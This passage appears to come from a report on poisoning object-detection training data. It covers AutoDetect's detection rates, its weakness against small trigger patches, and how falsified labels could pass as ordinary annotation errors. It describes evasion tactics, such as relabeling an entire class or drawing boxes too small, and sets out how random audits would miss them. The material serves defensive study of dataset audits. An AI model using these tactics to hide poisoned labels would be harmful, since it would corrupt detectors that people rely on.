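Half of the images used to test AutoDetect contained a patch, which is far more than most attackers would need. Suppose AutoDetect is right about 95% of both clean and poisoned images, and an attacker has poisoned 100 images out of 10,000. It would flag 95 poisoned images and 495 clean ones, so about one in six flagged images would be poisoned. Checking those 590 images by hand would still be much less work than checking all 10,000.

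Small patches are a bigger problem for AutoDetect, whose AUROC on COCO fell to 52.7% for patches of 15 × 15 pixels and 50.3% for patches of 10 × 10. Matching the window to the 10 × 10 patch raised its AUROC only to 63.2%. Liezenga and colleagues question whether such small patches can poison a detector, but in their own tests of YOLOv10 at 30% poisoning, the 10 × 10 patch had the highest success rate.

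They also expect AutoDetect to do poorly against attacks that don't use a patch, such as faint optimised noise. They did not test whether removing the flagged images would produce a safer detector.

### What accidental errors can't show about attacks

None of these studies documents the deliberate poisoning of a detector in real use. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the dataset studies looked for false labels, not for the people responsible. A false "minor" label looks the same in the file whether the annotator was dishonest or careless. Consistent errors alone don't prove intent either. Tkachenko and colleagues found various street signs labelled "stop sign" in COCO, presumably because the annotators had no better class to choose.

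The small gains from retraining do not show that an attack would do little harm. Many of the corrected errors involved small, partly hidden or crowded objects, and the errors were not chosen to cause a particular mistake. An attacker could falsify the same number of labels on large, obvious objects in one class.

Accidental error rates help show which poisoned labels could pass as ordinary mistakes. Wrong class labels are rare in unpoisoned data, so an attacker who changes them risks being noticed. If 12% of all class labels were false, a random check of 100 would find about 12. But if an attacker relabeled every object of one class in a dataset with 80 equally common classes, only 1.25% of the labels would be false, and a random check of 100 would miss all of them 28% of the time. Checking ten labels from every class would expose the change.

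An attack is much easier to hide in missing records and inaccurate boxes, because honest annotators produce so many of them. A reviewer who found that 10% of the boxes in a COCO-like dataset were badly drawn would have no reason to suspect an attack. To notice an attack, the reviewer would have to check whether the boxes were too small much more often than too large.
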